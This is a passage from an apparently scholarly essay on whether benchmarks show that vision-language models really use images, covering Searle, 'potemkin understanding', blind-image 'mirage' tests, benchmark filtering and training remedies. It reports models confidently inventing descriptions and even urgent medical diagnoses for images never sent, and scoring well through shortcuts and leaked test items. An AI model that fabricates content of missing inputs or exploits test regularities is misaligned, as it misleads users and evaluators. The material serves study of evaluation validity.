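If ε is 5% and *n* is 100, this is about 0.6%. A hundred good answers are therefore strong evidence that the system can handle most questions of that kind. They don't rule out Block's machine, which can handle all of them, but Shieber rules it out on physical grounds. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, and the observable universe could not store a table of even fairly short ones. Any real system that passes must therefore produce its answers from something much smaller than such a table. Shieber's conclusion is very probable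 rather than logically proven, and it depends on the assumption that the machine fits inside the universe.

The argument is even stronger for images. Many image models have used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour channels of 8 bits each. One such picture takes up

224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits,

so there are 2^1,204,224 possible pictures, or about 10^362,500. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Most of these pictures look like static, and a table could leave them out. But even if only one in 10^300,000 looked like a photograph, the table would need 10^62,500 rows for each question.

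A shortcut, by contrast, takes up almost no space. "If the bus is green, answer 17" fits on one line and covers an unlimited number of photographs. Suppose this rule gives the wrong answer for only one in a thousand of the photographs a tester might draw. It will then answer a hundred random questions correctly about 90% of the time, since 0.999^100 is about 0.90. Shieber's reply therefore works against Block's machine but not against the shortcut. A shortcut and a real ability to read digits are both compact, and random questions cannot reliably separate them if they nearly always give the same answer. The tester has to look for the cases where they differ. The test by Geman and colleagues did this for guesses based on earlier answers, but not for guesses based on the wrong part of the photograph.

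Shieber's reply also requires fresh questions. The answers to 500 published four-option questions take up only 125 bytes, at two bits each, so Block's machine is easy to build for a fixed benchmark. A model that has memorised leaked test items works in much the same way.

### Whether a camera helps

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, an objection that no test result could answer. He imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules and passes back characters that they read as excellent answers. He is doing exactly what a computer does when it runs a program, and he does not understand a word of the Chinese.

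Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Critics think this begs the question, because a person who carried out such a program in his head might contain a second system that understood things he did not.

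A different reply, which Searle called the robot reply, bears directly on vision. Its proponents agreed that the room lacks understanding but attributed this to its isolation. They argued that if the computer were inside a robot with a television camera and limbs, its symbols would have the right connections to things in the world. Searle responded that by adding these connections, the reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough by itself. He also argued that the camera would not help the man in the room, because its signals would reach him as more characters, which he would look up like the rest without knowing that they came from a camera.

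Gemma 3 fits this description well. Its language model receives a photograph in the same format as words, and a person who did the arithmetic by hand would never see the street it shows. If Searle is right that a language model given only text does not understand, adding images does not make it understand. But his argument concerns understanding in the human sense and does not address grounding. Images clearly affect grounding, because without one the model's answer cannot depend on the digits on the bus.

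In *Minds, Machines and Searle* (1989), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that Searle had dismissed the robot too quickly. A sensor turns light into signals rather than manipulating symbols, so the man in the room cannot do its job by following a rulebook. If someone hands him the sensor's output, he is no longer doing everything the robot does, so we can't infer anything about the robot from his failure to understand.

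In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad argued that words must at some point connect to things in a way that does not depend on other words. Otherwise, a system is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, who goes from one string of characters to another forever. He proposed starting with a learnt ability to recognise things by sight. A system that can recognise horses and stripes can then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first one it meets. In a 1989 paper, Harnad had already called for a "total" Turing test, in which a robot has to do everything that people can do with objects as well as with words. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review of comparisons between brains and neural networks, describes a similar "embodied Turing test", in which a machine has to match the sensorimotor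 skill of a living counterpart.

A vision-language model meets part of Harnad's demand. It can match "zebra" to photographs of zebras, which a model trained only on text cannot do. But it receives its pictures as files and can answer questions about objects without having to interact with them physically. Whether that matters depends on what someone wants to certify. As a condition for understanding, the total test seems too strict, since a person who is completely paralysed can still understand what is happening in a street. Turing deliberately left out bodily skills because he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty contest. But it would be reckless to use a less demanding test for a robot that has to act in a street. Harnad acknowledged that even a robot that passed the total test might have no mind, and that we cannot be certain other people have minds either.

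Blaha and colleagues take a more practical view of Searle's room and ask whether tests can still help find the points where the appearance of understanding breaks down. A system has such points only if it fails somewhere, and Searle's imaginary room never fails.

### Why exams work for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses the haiku to explain why a short exam can certify a person's understanding of a concept. Most people who can define a haiku can also recognise one. Someone who believes that its lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and exam writers choose questions that reveal those misunderstandings.

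In the formal version of the argument, an interpretation *f* of a concept marks every relevant item as valid (1) or invalid (0). Call the correct interpretation *f*₀, and let *H* be the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of items *S* for which the following holds:

if *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*₀.

A person who judges every item in the keystone correctly must therefore have the concept. A model's interpretation comes from another set, *L*, which may include mistakes that no person would make. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets the whole keystone right but has the wrong interpretation. They conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if *L* = *H*.

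The tester needs only that no wrong interpretation in *L* gets all of *S* right. A model could misread buses in ways that would never occur to a person, and a test would still be valid if its items caught those misreadings. But the tester would have to know what the misreadings were. Teachers can learn which mistakes to expect because generations of students have made the same ones. Testers have had only a few years with these models, and a new model may make new mistakes.

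Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins in seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined, they failed on average 40% of the time at producing an example under given constraints and 40% of the time at editing one. The published potemkin rate for classifying examples is 0.55, on a scale where pure guessing scores 1, so the models got about 27.5% wrong. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then, when asked, correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

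Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models are consistent. A model generated an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate conversation. The average inconsistency was 0.22 on the same scale, where guessing scores 1. For a more general measure, they had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer those questions and then grade the answers. Errors in the models' grading gave a rate of 0.62. They call this a lower bound, because the rate does not rise when a model marks its own wrong answer as correct.

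Both procedures are meant to reveal misunderstanding, but they rank the models differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were by far the most inconsistent in the first, at 0.64 and 0.61, yet scored better than average in the second, at 0.46 and 0.36. Nine models are too few to support a strong conclusion. Still, tests of the same construct should agree, so these two do not provide a single measure of potemkin understanding.

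*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, disputes the assumption about people. It argues that students can pass exams by memorising definitions and standard problems, without deep understanding, and that Mancoridis and colleagues give no way to prove that a given keystone is sufficient. This is a good objection to treating a correct definition as proof that a person understands, but it doesn't support the same inference about a model. If anything, it makes exams less convincing for both. Mancoridis and colleagues did consider larger keystones in a simulation, where they required a correct definition and several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept. Performance on further questions improved only modestly.

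More seriously, they did not give the same tasks to people. To answer the worry that people might fail too, they show mistakes that they judge nobody who understood the concept would make. The rhyming example is convincing. But the argument depends on people who pass the keystone also passing the follow-up questions, and striking examples cannot show how often they do.

The models in that study are now old. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the same idea to newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They then tested whether a model could use the rule in five other ways:

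- write a program that carries it out;
- tell valid pairs of grids from invalid ones;
- make up a new pair;
- repair a faulty pair;
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

On the standard task, the models solved between 63% and 89% of the 400 public puzzles. They passed all five additional tests on only 21% to 58% of those puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles that Beger and colleagues made. Models often contradicted their own rule even when they had stated it correctly.

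Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each of five unrelated tests 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time, so Beger and colleagues report this kind of baseline beside their results. They also ran most models at a low reasoning setting to save money, and higher settings might have narrowed the gap. Like Mancoridis and colleagues, they lack a proper human comparison. Two or three team members tried each new puzzle, and the team kept it if at least one of them produced the right grid. The results still show that the problem did not disappear with the models of 2024. A high score on one use of a rule is weak evidence of success on its other uses, even when they look like the same skill to a person.

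Passes were also unstable. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 of the public puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but it passed only 146 puzzles in both runs.

### When a failure misleads

Such failures do not always mean that a model lacks the ability. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone used a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. People who know the grammar of their language can still fail to follow a long sentence because their memory is limited. Firestone argued that researchers who compare people with machines often overlook such limits.

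One of his examples concerns pictures designed to fool image classifiers. A classifier may label a meaningless pattern "armadillo" with great confidence, but it has to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person can say that the pattern shows no object. People did much better than chance when Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen. The machine's answer was still wrong, but it had more in common with human vision than a comparison with people's unrestricted answers had suggested.

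A model may fail to read "17" on the bus because shrinking the photograph has blurred the digits, not because it cannot read numbers. The tester can check by cropping the picture and asking again. Some of the potemkins may have similar explanations. A language model works on tokens, which do not necessarily match the sounds of words, and this could make rhyming difficult even for a model that knows what a rhyme is.

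This kind of explanation can be overused, because someone can think of a limit that might have caused almost any failure, and then no result would count against a model's competence. The explanation is credible only if removing the limit removes the failure, as cropping the photograph would do. The cause of a failure also matters less in a safety case than it does to a psychologist. If the deployed system will shrink every photograph, a fire service should care about the failure whatever its cause, because competence that never shows in performance is of no use to it.

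### How benchmark makers defend their tests

If exams certify people only because exam writers know how people go wrong, a benchmark maker who claims that a score shows "reasoning" should explain what else could have produced the score. Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers do this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for ones that described benchmarks for language models, and used GPT-4o mini to discard irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine experts then read the rest and answered 21 questions about each of the 445 benchmarks that remained.

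About a fifth of the benchmarks did not define what they measured, and 47.8% of the definitions the others gave were contested. In 61.2% of cases, the ability being measured was a composite of several others. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such parts separately, which is good advice for MMMU because it tests both visual perception and specialist knowledge. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

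The choice of items can also limit what a score means without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A high score therefore does not predict performance with large numbers. Their recommendations include rewording questions, keeping some items secret and studying whether errors come from a lack of the ability being tested or from something else. They illustrate this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which they consider a generally valid test of solving such problems but less clearly a test of "logical reasoning".

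The review covered only papers from 2018 to 2024 and left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Two experts independently read a sample of 46 papers and agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Small differences between the review's percentages therefore mean little, but its overall findings do not depend on them.

Statistics can help less than one might hope. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes the latent factor model as the simplest mathematical expression of convergent and discriminant validity. In its most basic form, the score of model *i* on test *j*, measured from the average, is

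*x*ᵢⱼ = λⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ,

where θᵢ is the model's level of the ability, λⱼ is how strongly the test reflects it, and εᵢⱼ is everything else. If the "everything else" is unrelated from one test to the next, only the ability can make two tests correlate. Now suppose that a shortcut helps on both tests. Models that have learnt it will score higher on both, and the tests will correlate even if neither measures the ability at all. Two sets of photographs from the city where route 17 has green buses would show excellent convergent validity. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recognised this problem in 1959 and advised measuring each trait by several quite different methods. For a vision-language model, that means at least some tests in which the shortcut and the ability give different answers.

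### What is left for experiment

Searle assumed that the Chinese room gives perfect answers, so no set of answers can settle his question of whether it understands. Experiments can test whether a model's answers are grounded and how well it can do using shortcuts. The simplest is to remove the photograph and count how many questions the model still answers correctly.

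## Experiments that withhold the image

A tester can measure how much a model's score depends on the images by asking the same questions without them. If the model does equally well, its original score is no evidence that it can see, because a model that ignored every image would have earned the same score.

A model that answers well without the images may still have used them when it had them. People who see the woman running along the wet street will mostly give the same reason for her running as people who only read the question. High blind accuracy is a weakness of the test because it means a model *could* have earned much of its score without the images. To find out whether the model did use them, the tester needs questions that the model can't answer blind.

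Withholding the image also shows whether the model detects its absence, which is separate from whether it answers correctly. A model could report that there is no image and still guess the right answer, or it could describe an image that nobody sent and get the answer wrong.

### Descriptions of missing images

In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues measured how often models fail to flag a missing image. Their test, Phantom-0, contains no images, only 200 questions about them, with ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, number plates, birds and circuit diagrams. The researchers sent each question as plain text through developer interfaces, without mentioning that the image was missing. If a question also made sense without an image, such as "What phase is the moon in?", they added an instruction to answer from the image. GPT-5 then judged the replies, counting each as a mirage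 unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed some uncertainty.

Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and said there were exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue was on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

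The rate depends heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common evaluation instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. Models detected the missing image more often in the developers' own chat applications, but adding a line that gave the number of attachments as one seemed to remove this advantage.

They used such a line in a further experiment, asking Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them and included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A failed upload could therefore produce an urgent finding. Because the prompt falsely stated that there was an image, the experiment is most relevant to software that loses a file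 but still reports it as attached.

GPT-5's judgements could have inflated the 60% figure. Ahmed and colleagues gave the same judging instructions to a smaller model and compared its verdicts with human labels, using replies to black images and to images that did not match the question. The smaller model classed 49.0% of the replies as mirages, while the human labellers classed 24.6% that way. Most of the excess came from mismatched images, where the smaller model often gave no credit for describing what was really there. It agreed well with the human labellers on black images. Phantom-0 is closer to the black-image case, so its main result probably holds.

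Newer models also answer when they should not. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. A quarter of the inputs paired a question with its own image. The other three quarters were invalid because they paired the question with a black image, an image from another field or a different image of the same kind. The published mirage rates range from 57.3% to 75.0%, but these are shares of all inputs, so the highest possible rate is 75%. As shares of the invalid inputs, they range from 76% to 100%.

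These results don't show that the models ignore the images they do receive, because a model that can read every bus number correctly might still invent one when given no photograph.

### How much of the score remains

Asadi and colleagues therefore also measured blind accuracy. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks: MMMU-Pro, with its university questions, two benchmarks about videos, and three about medical or microscope images. They left out the images and kept the prompts the same. Their measure is the mirage score:

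mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

The models' average mirage scores were between 70% and 80%. The benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

This ratio treats lucky guesses as if they were knowledge. Suppose that a model gets 80% of a set of yes/no questions right with the images and tosses a coin without them. Its mirage score is 50/80, or 63%, although the text has told it nothing. A fairer ratio subtracts the chance level *c* from both scores:

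(accuracy without images − *c*) / (accuracy with images − *c*).

Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions correctly, or 47.9%, against 76.0% with images, which gives a simple ratio of 0.63. Asadi and colleagues describe these questions as having four options, so chance is 25%. Subtracting chance from both scores gives a corrected ratio of 0.229/0.510, or 0.45. The other two benchmarks have five options, so chance is 20%.

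| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Simple ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
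| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The correction reduces the average of these nine ratios from 0.63 to 0.47. The MMMU-Pro rows are uncertain because that benchmark also exists with up to ten options. With ten options, GPT-5.1's corrected ratio would be 0.57. Gemini 3 Pro's 81.0% also matches the score Google published. If the researchers took it from there, the two columns may come from different versions of the test.

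The counts also conflict with one of the study's strongest claims, that blind accuracy was larger in every case than the accuracy the images added. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% blind, and the images added 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% blind, and the images added 39.9 points. Unless the claim rests on different runs, it is wrong in these two cases.

The central finding still holds, because even the lowest blind score is far above chance. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 MicroVQA questions correctly without the images, where guessing would give about 208, plus or minus 13. If GPT-5.1 answered some MMMU-Pro questions correctly from the text and guessed the rest, it answered about 31% of the questions from the text. A buyer who reads the 76% score as a measure of sight alone is badly mistaken, because models can answer some of the questions without the images.

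Some of the knowledge that lets models answer without the image may come from the benchmarks themselves. The prompts named the benchmark, and in a separate comparison without images, Gemini 3 Pro did better on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark than when it didn't. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that models have learnt patterns from published training sets and leaked test items.

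They also compared two ways of withholding the image from GPT-5.1. In one, they left it out without saying so. In the other, they told the model that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, with a reason. The second method produced lower scores on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, the model scored lower with the notice in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two. If the notice made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in a thousand trials.

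Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model works differently when it behaves as if an image were present, using patterns that it does not use when it is asked to guess. A simpler explanation is that the notice makes the model more cautious, or that the request for a reason changes how it answers. A test of one model with one wording cannot settle which explanation is right. But benchmark makers often look for guessable questions by asking a model to guess, and this result suggests that they will miss some.

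### A chest X-ray test without X-rays

Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that cannot accept images, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out part of the benchmark, it outscored all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that resembled those in the answer key.

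Qwen 2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test items. The model must have learnt patterns that the training questions share with the held-out ones, in wording, answer options or the frequency of different findings.

The result shows that a system with no access to X-rays can come top of this benchmark, so a top score is not evidence that a system can read them. It does not show that the leading models reached their scores without using the images. The comparison with radiologists is less alarming than it sounds, because the model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and the radiologists had not.

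Gary Marcus drew a much broader conclusion in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*. He called the findings damning and inferred that many jobs that depend on visual understanding, such as civil engineering and film editing, are probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques. Asadi and colleagues claim only that current tests often can't distinguish visual understanding from good inference without the image. They don't claim that models never use images or that every high score is invalid. Their finding is a reason to doubt a test result, but it doesn't show how well a model would do an engineer's job.

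### Filtering out the questions that models can guess

If some questions need no image, the obvious remedy is to delete them. Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the benchmark without images.
2. Delete each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Compare the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this deleted 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0% of MicroVQA.

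B-Clean would have deleted many of these questions by chance alone. A random guesser misses a four-option question three times in four, so three independent guessers all miss it with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. B-Clean would therefore delete about 58% of a four-option benchmark even if no model could answer any question from the text. For five options the figure is 49%. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule with five models to their own mixture of multiple-choice questions. It deleted 61.0%, fewer than the 69.9% they would expect from random guessing, partly because the models declined to answer or returned nothing on many questions. The percentage that B-Clean deletes is therefore a poor estimate of the share of questions that need no image.

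*MMGist* reports a filter that is much less sensitive to luck. Five models from different companies answered each of 23,250 questions eight times without the image. The filter removed a question only if the models' average accuracy on it was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. Even if each model always repeated the same random guess, the filter would remove only about 10% of four-option questions by chance. It removed 40.7% of all the questions. Average accuracy without the image was 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams.

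The models' accuracy on the questions that B-Clean keeps is more informative than the number of questions it deletes. On the MMMU-Pro questions it keeps, the three models answered between 67.1% and 72.8% correctly with the images. None of them had answered any of these questions correctly without the images, and guessing would get about 25% right. The images must account for most of the difference, so this is good evidence that the models use them.

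On the rest of MicroVQA, the three models scored 15.4%, 22.1% and 23.2%, about what you would expect from guessing. On the whole benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro had answered about 382 more questions correctly with the images than without them. By subtraction, about 326 of these were questions that another model had answered correctly without the image. Perhaps questions that are easy to answer from the text are also easy to answer from the image. Or Gemini 3 Pro may have handled the missing image badly, and answered from the text once the prompt contained any image at all. In that case, the difference between its scores with and without the images overstates how much it used them.

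The scores on the remaining questions may also be too low. Deleting the questions a model gets right leaves behind questions with misleading wording or a wrong answer key. *MMGist* found 695 questions that 12 models all got wrong even when given the images, and human reviewers judged 27.8% of these questions faulty.

Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that B-Clean may miss some guessable questions, and that its scores are only valid for comparing the models used in the filtering. They also emphasise that two of the three rankings changed, but the changes are small. Gemini 3 Pro came first on every benchmark before and after filtering. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points on 428 questions, where the margin of error for each score is more than four points. Deleting questions also cannot stop a model from inventing images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) argues that some mirages lie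 in the model's visual representations, which cleaning the text does not change.

### Training on the test set

A blind test finds the questions that a model can already answer without the image. It misses patterns that no model has learnt yet but that the next one might. To find these before a benchmark comes out, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, recommend that its makers train a text-only model on the test questions and answers, which is normally forbidden. They split the questions into five groups, train the model on four, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it. If training raises the score, the text contains patterns that a model can exploit.

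Brown and colleagues tested Qwen2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench without the videos or images. VSI-Bench contains questions about the number, size and position of objects in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench contains similar questions about images. The questions in both benchmarks were generated from templates.

| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after | Change |
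|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Some of the gains come from predictable answers. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". Among CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer to the camera, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 that include them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that include one.

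The small model learnt almost nothing from MMMU's questions, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice ones correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge that GPT-4o already had. A benchmark can therefore pass one of these checks and fail the other. Without images, the untrained model scored about 25% on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, but training raised its score by only 5.4 points on MMStar and by 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

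Developers can get similar gains without training on the test answers, because they can generate training questions from the same templates, with the same regularities. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 such questions about other rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. A reader who saw only the first number would probably conclude that the model had become much better at judging space.

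They then removed 54% of the VSI-Bench questions, using rules written to target predictable answers. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with video fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between them grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas random deletion left it unchanged. A blind model can still exploit a good deal in the remaining questions. A small gain from training also doesn't show that a benchmark is free of exploitable patterns, because a stronger model might find some that Qwen2-7B missed.

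### Newer models and other kinds of questions

Deleting questions that current models can guess protects a benchmark only temporarily. Video-MME excludes questions that a leading model could answer without the video when the benchmark was made. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models only the questions and answer options from Video-MME and two other video benchmarks.

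| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 25.0% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 51.3% | 58.2% |
| Video-MMMU | 9.8% | 38.6% | 41.0% | 52.7% | 61.1% |
| MMVU | 19.8% | 46.6% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 63.4% |

They conclude that 40–60% of the questions need no video, though that figure again includes lucky guesses. With the usual correction for guessing, GPT-4o could answer about 29% of Video-MME from the text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 44%. The increase matters more than the exact level, because a model's total score can rise as its language abilities improve, even if it gets no better at using the video. In some of the comparisons between older and newer models, the part of the score that depended on the video stayed flat or shrank.

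This does not always hold. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than its predecessor without images on all three benchmarks, but higher with images. Blind scores also depend on how often a model declines to answer, which developers can change without affecting its ability to interpret images.

The kind of question makes an even larger difference. Ahmed and colleagues put 4,751 questions from ten sources to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the images. These are the average scores on some of the sources:

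| Questions about | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12% | 89% |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9% | 84% |
| Infographics (InfographicVQA) | 34% | 88% |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 61% | 74% |
| Microscope images (MicroVQA) | 57% | 60% |
| Medical cases (MedXpertQA-MM) | 41% | 43% |

The models needed the image to read documents, but they did almost as well without it on questions that require expert knowledge. People might take success on those questions as the stronger proof of visual reasoning.

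Ahmed and colleagues cut most answers off after 128 tokens, which penalises models that write out their reasoning first, and GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions it was asked without the image. These problems may partly explain the small gains on medical questions. But problems like these could not produce the 77-point gain on scanned documents, so the models plainly use the images on those questions.

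### Why training allows it

In the account by Ahmed and colleagues, the training loss separates a model that ignores images from one that uses them only by the information that the image adds to the question. A yes/no question shows how small that can be. Suppose the image always settles the answer, but the answer to such questions is "yes" 90% of the time. Without the image, the remaining uncertainty is

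−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Suppose a model can't see the image and has only the answer frequencies to go on. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the lowest average loss it can reach is 1 bit per question. If "yes" is correct nine times out of ten, the model can be right 90% of the time by always answering "yes", and its lowest average loss is about 0.47 bits. Seeing the image can therefore reduce the loss by less than half as much on these questions as on the balanced ones.

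This explains why training may put only weak pressure on a model to use images. The model won't necessarily ignore them, because training still favours using them if they add any information. Whether it ignores them depends on how training proceeds. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the language model has already had a great deal of training when images are first introduced, so it may learn to answer from the text before it learns to use the picture.

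In their account, a more direct cause of mirages is that ordinary training lacks missing or mismatched images. Their remedy, TIDE, has two stages. In the first, the adapter between the vision encoder and the language model learns to match a question with its own images rather than with four wrong sets. In the second, the language model receives each training question four times: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image from another field. It learns to answer when given the right image and decline in the other three cases.

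Ahmed and colleagues applied this to ten models. The averages for four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show both the benefit and the cost:

| Input | Response measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Image from another field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | Declines to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

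After the training, the model declined to answer roughly one in seven questions for which it had the right image. This rate varied between runs from 3.5% to 25.0%. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, it reached 44.3%, and accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Wrong images of the same kind remained the hardest case, as would occur if a fire service's software sent the model a picture from the wrong street camera.

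Further experiments support the explanation based on missing examples. Training only on right images raised the mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding black images to the training data eliminated mirages on black images but left the rate at 91.6% on wrong ones. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the overall rate at 77.3%. The model learned to decline a particular kind of bad input only after seeing examples of it.

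The part of the account about information has less support. In theory, the first stage should score each candidate image by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a model that way in an earlier study, the mirage rate stayed near its original level. The simpler matching task they used instead raised the rate by itself, from 45.0% to 72.6%. TIDE's success is therefore evidence that models need examples of when to decline, but it hardly tests whether uninformative questions teach them to ignore images.

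Developers can also check the inputs without changing the model. Miah and colleagues' system uses a separate, fixed image-text model to measure how well parts of the image match the question, and withholds the answer if the match is poor. Used alone, this check let through about 10% of the invalid inputs. Ahmed and colleagues found that the best checks of this type could match TIDE on mirages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but with these checks the model correctly answered about 40% of questions about valid images, compared with 45% after TIDE and 55% for the original model.

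Neither remedy makes a correct answer about a valid image more trustworthy, because a model that always declines to answer when the image is black can still answer "17" whenever the image shows a green bus.

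## Experiments that change the image or the accompanying text

A tester can detect a model that answers "17" for any green bus by changing the digits in the image to 71. This edit produces a counterfactual image, in which the same question has a different correct answer. A grounded model must change its answer too.

Withholding the image can't distinguish a model that reads the digits from one that relies on the colour, because it removes both cues. The model also can't properly answer the question without the image, so a low score may only mean that it declined to guess. A question about a counterfactual image has a correct answer, which the model has to get from the image.

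The tester should also make the opposite edit, painting the bus red and leaving the digits alone. The answer should stay "17". Without this control, a model that changes its answer after any edit would appear to be reading the number.

### Pairs of images and the group score

Researchers used this idea well before current models existed. VQA v2, the 2017 revision of the VQA dataset, paired questions with a second, similar photograph for which the answer was different, so models gained less from learning the usual answer to each question. Another variant, VQA-CP, arranged the questions so that the common answers in the test differed from those in the training data. Kafle and colleagues show that on VQA-CP's "How many" questions, a leading model of the time gave the answers that were common in training even more often than they occurred there.

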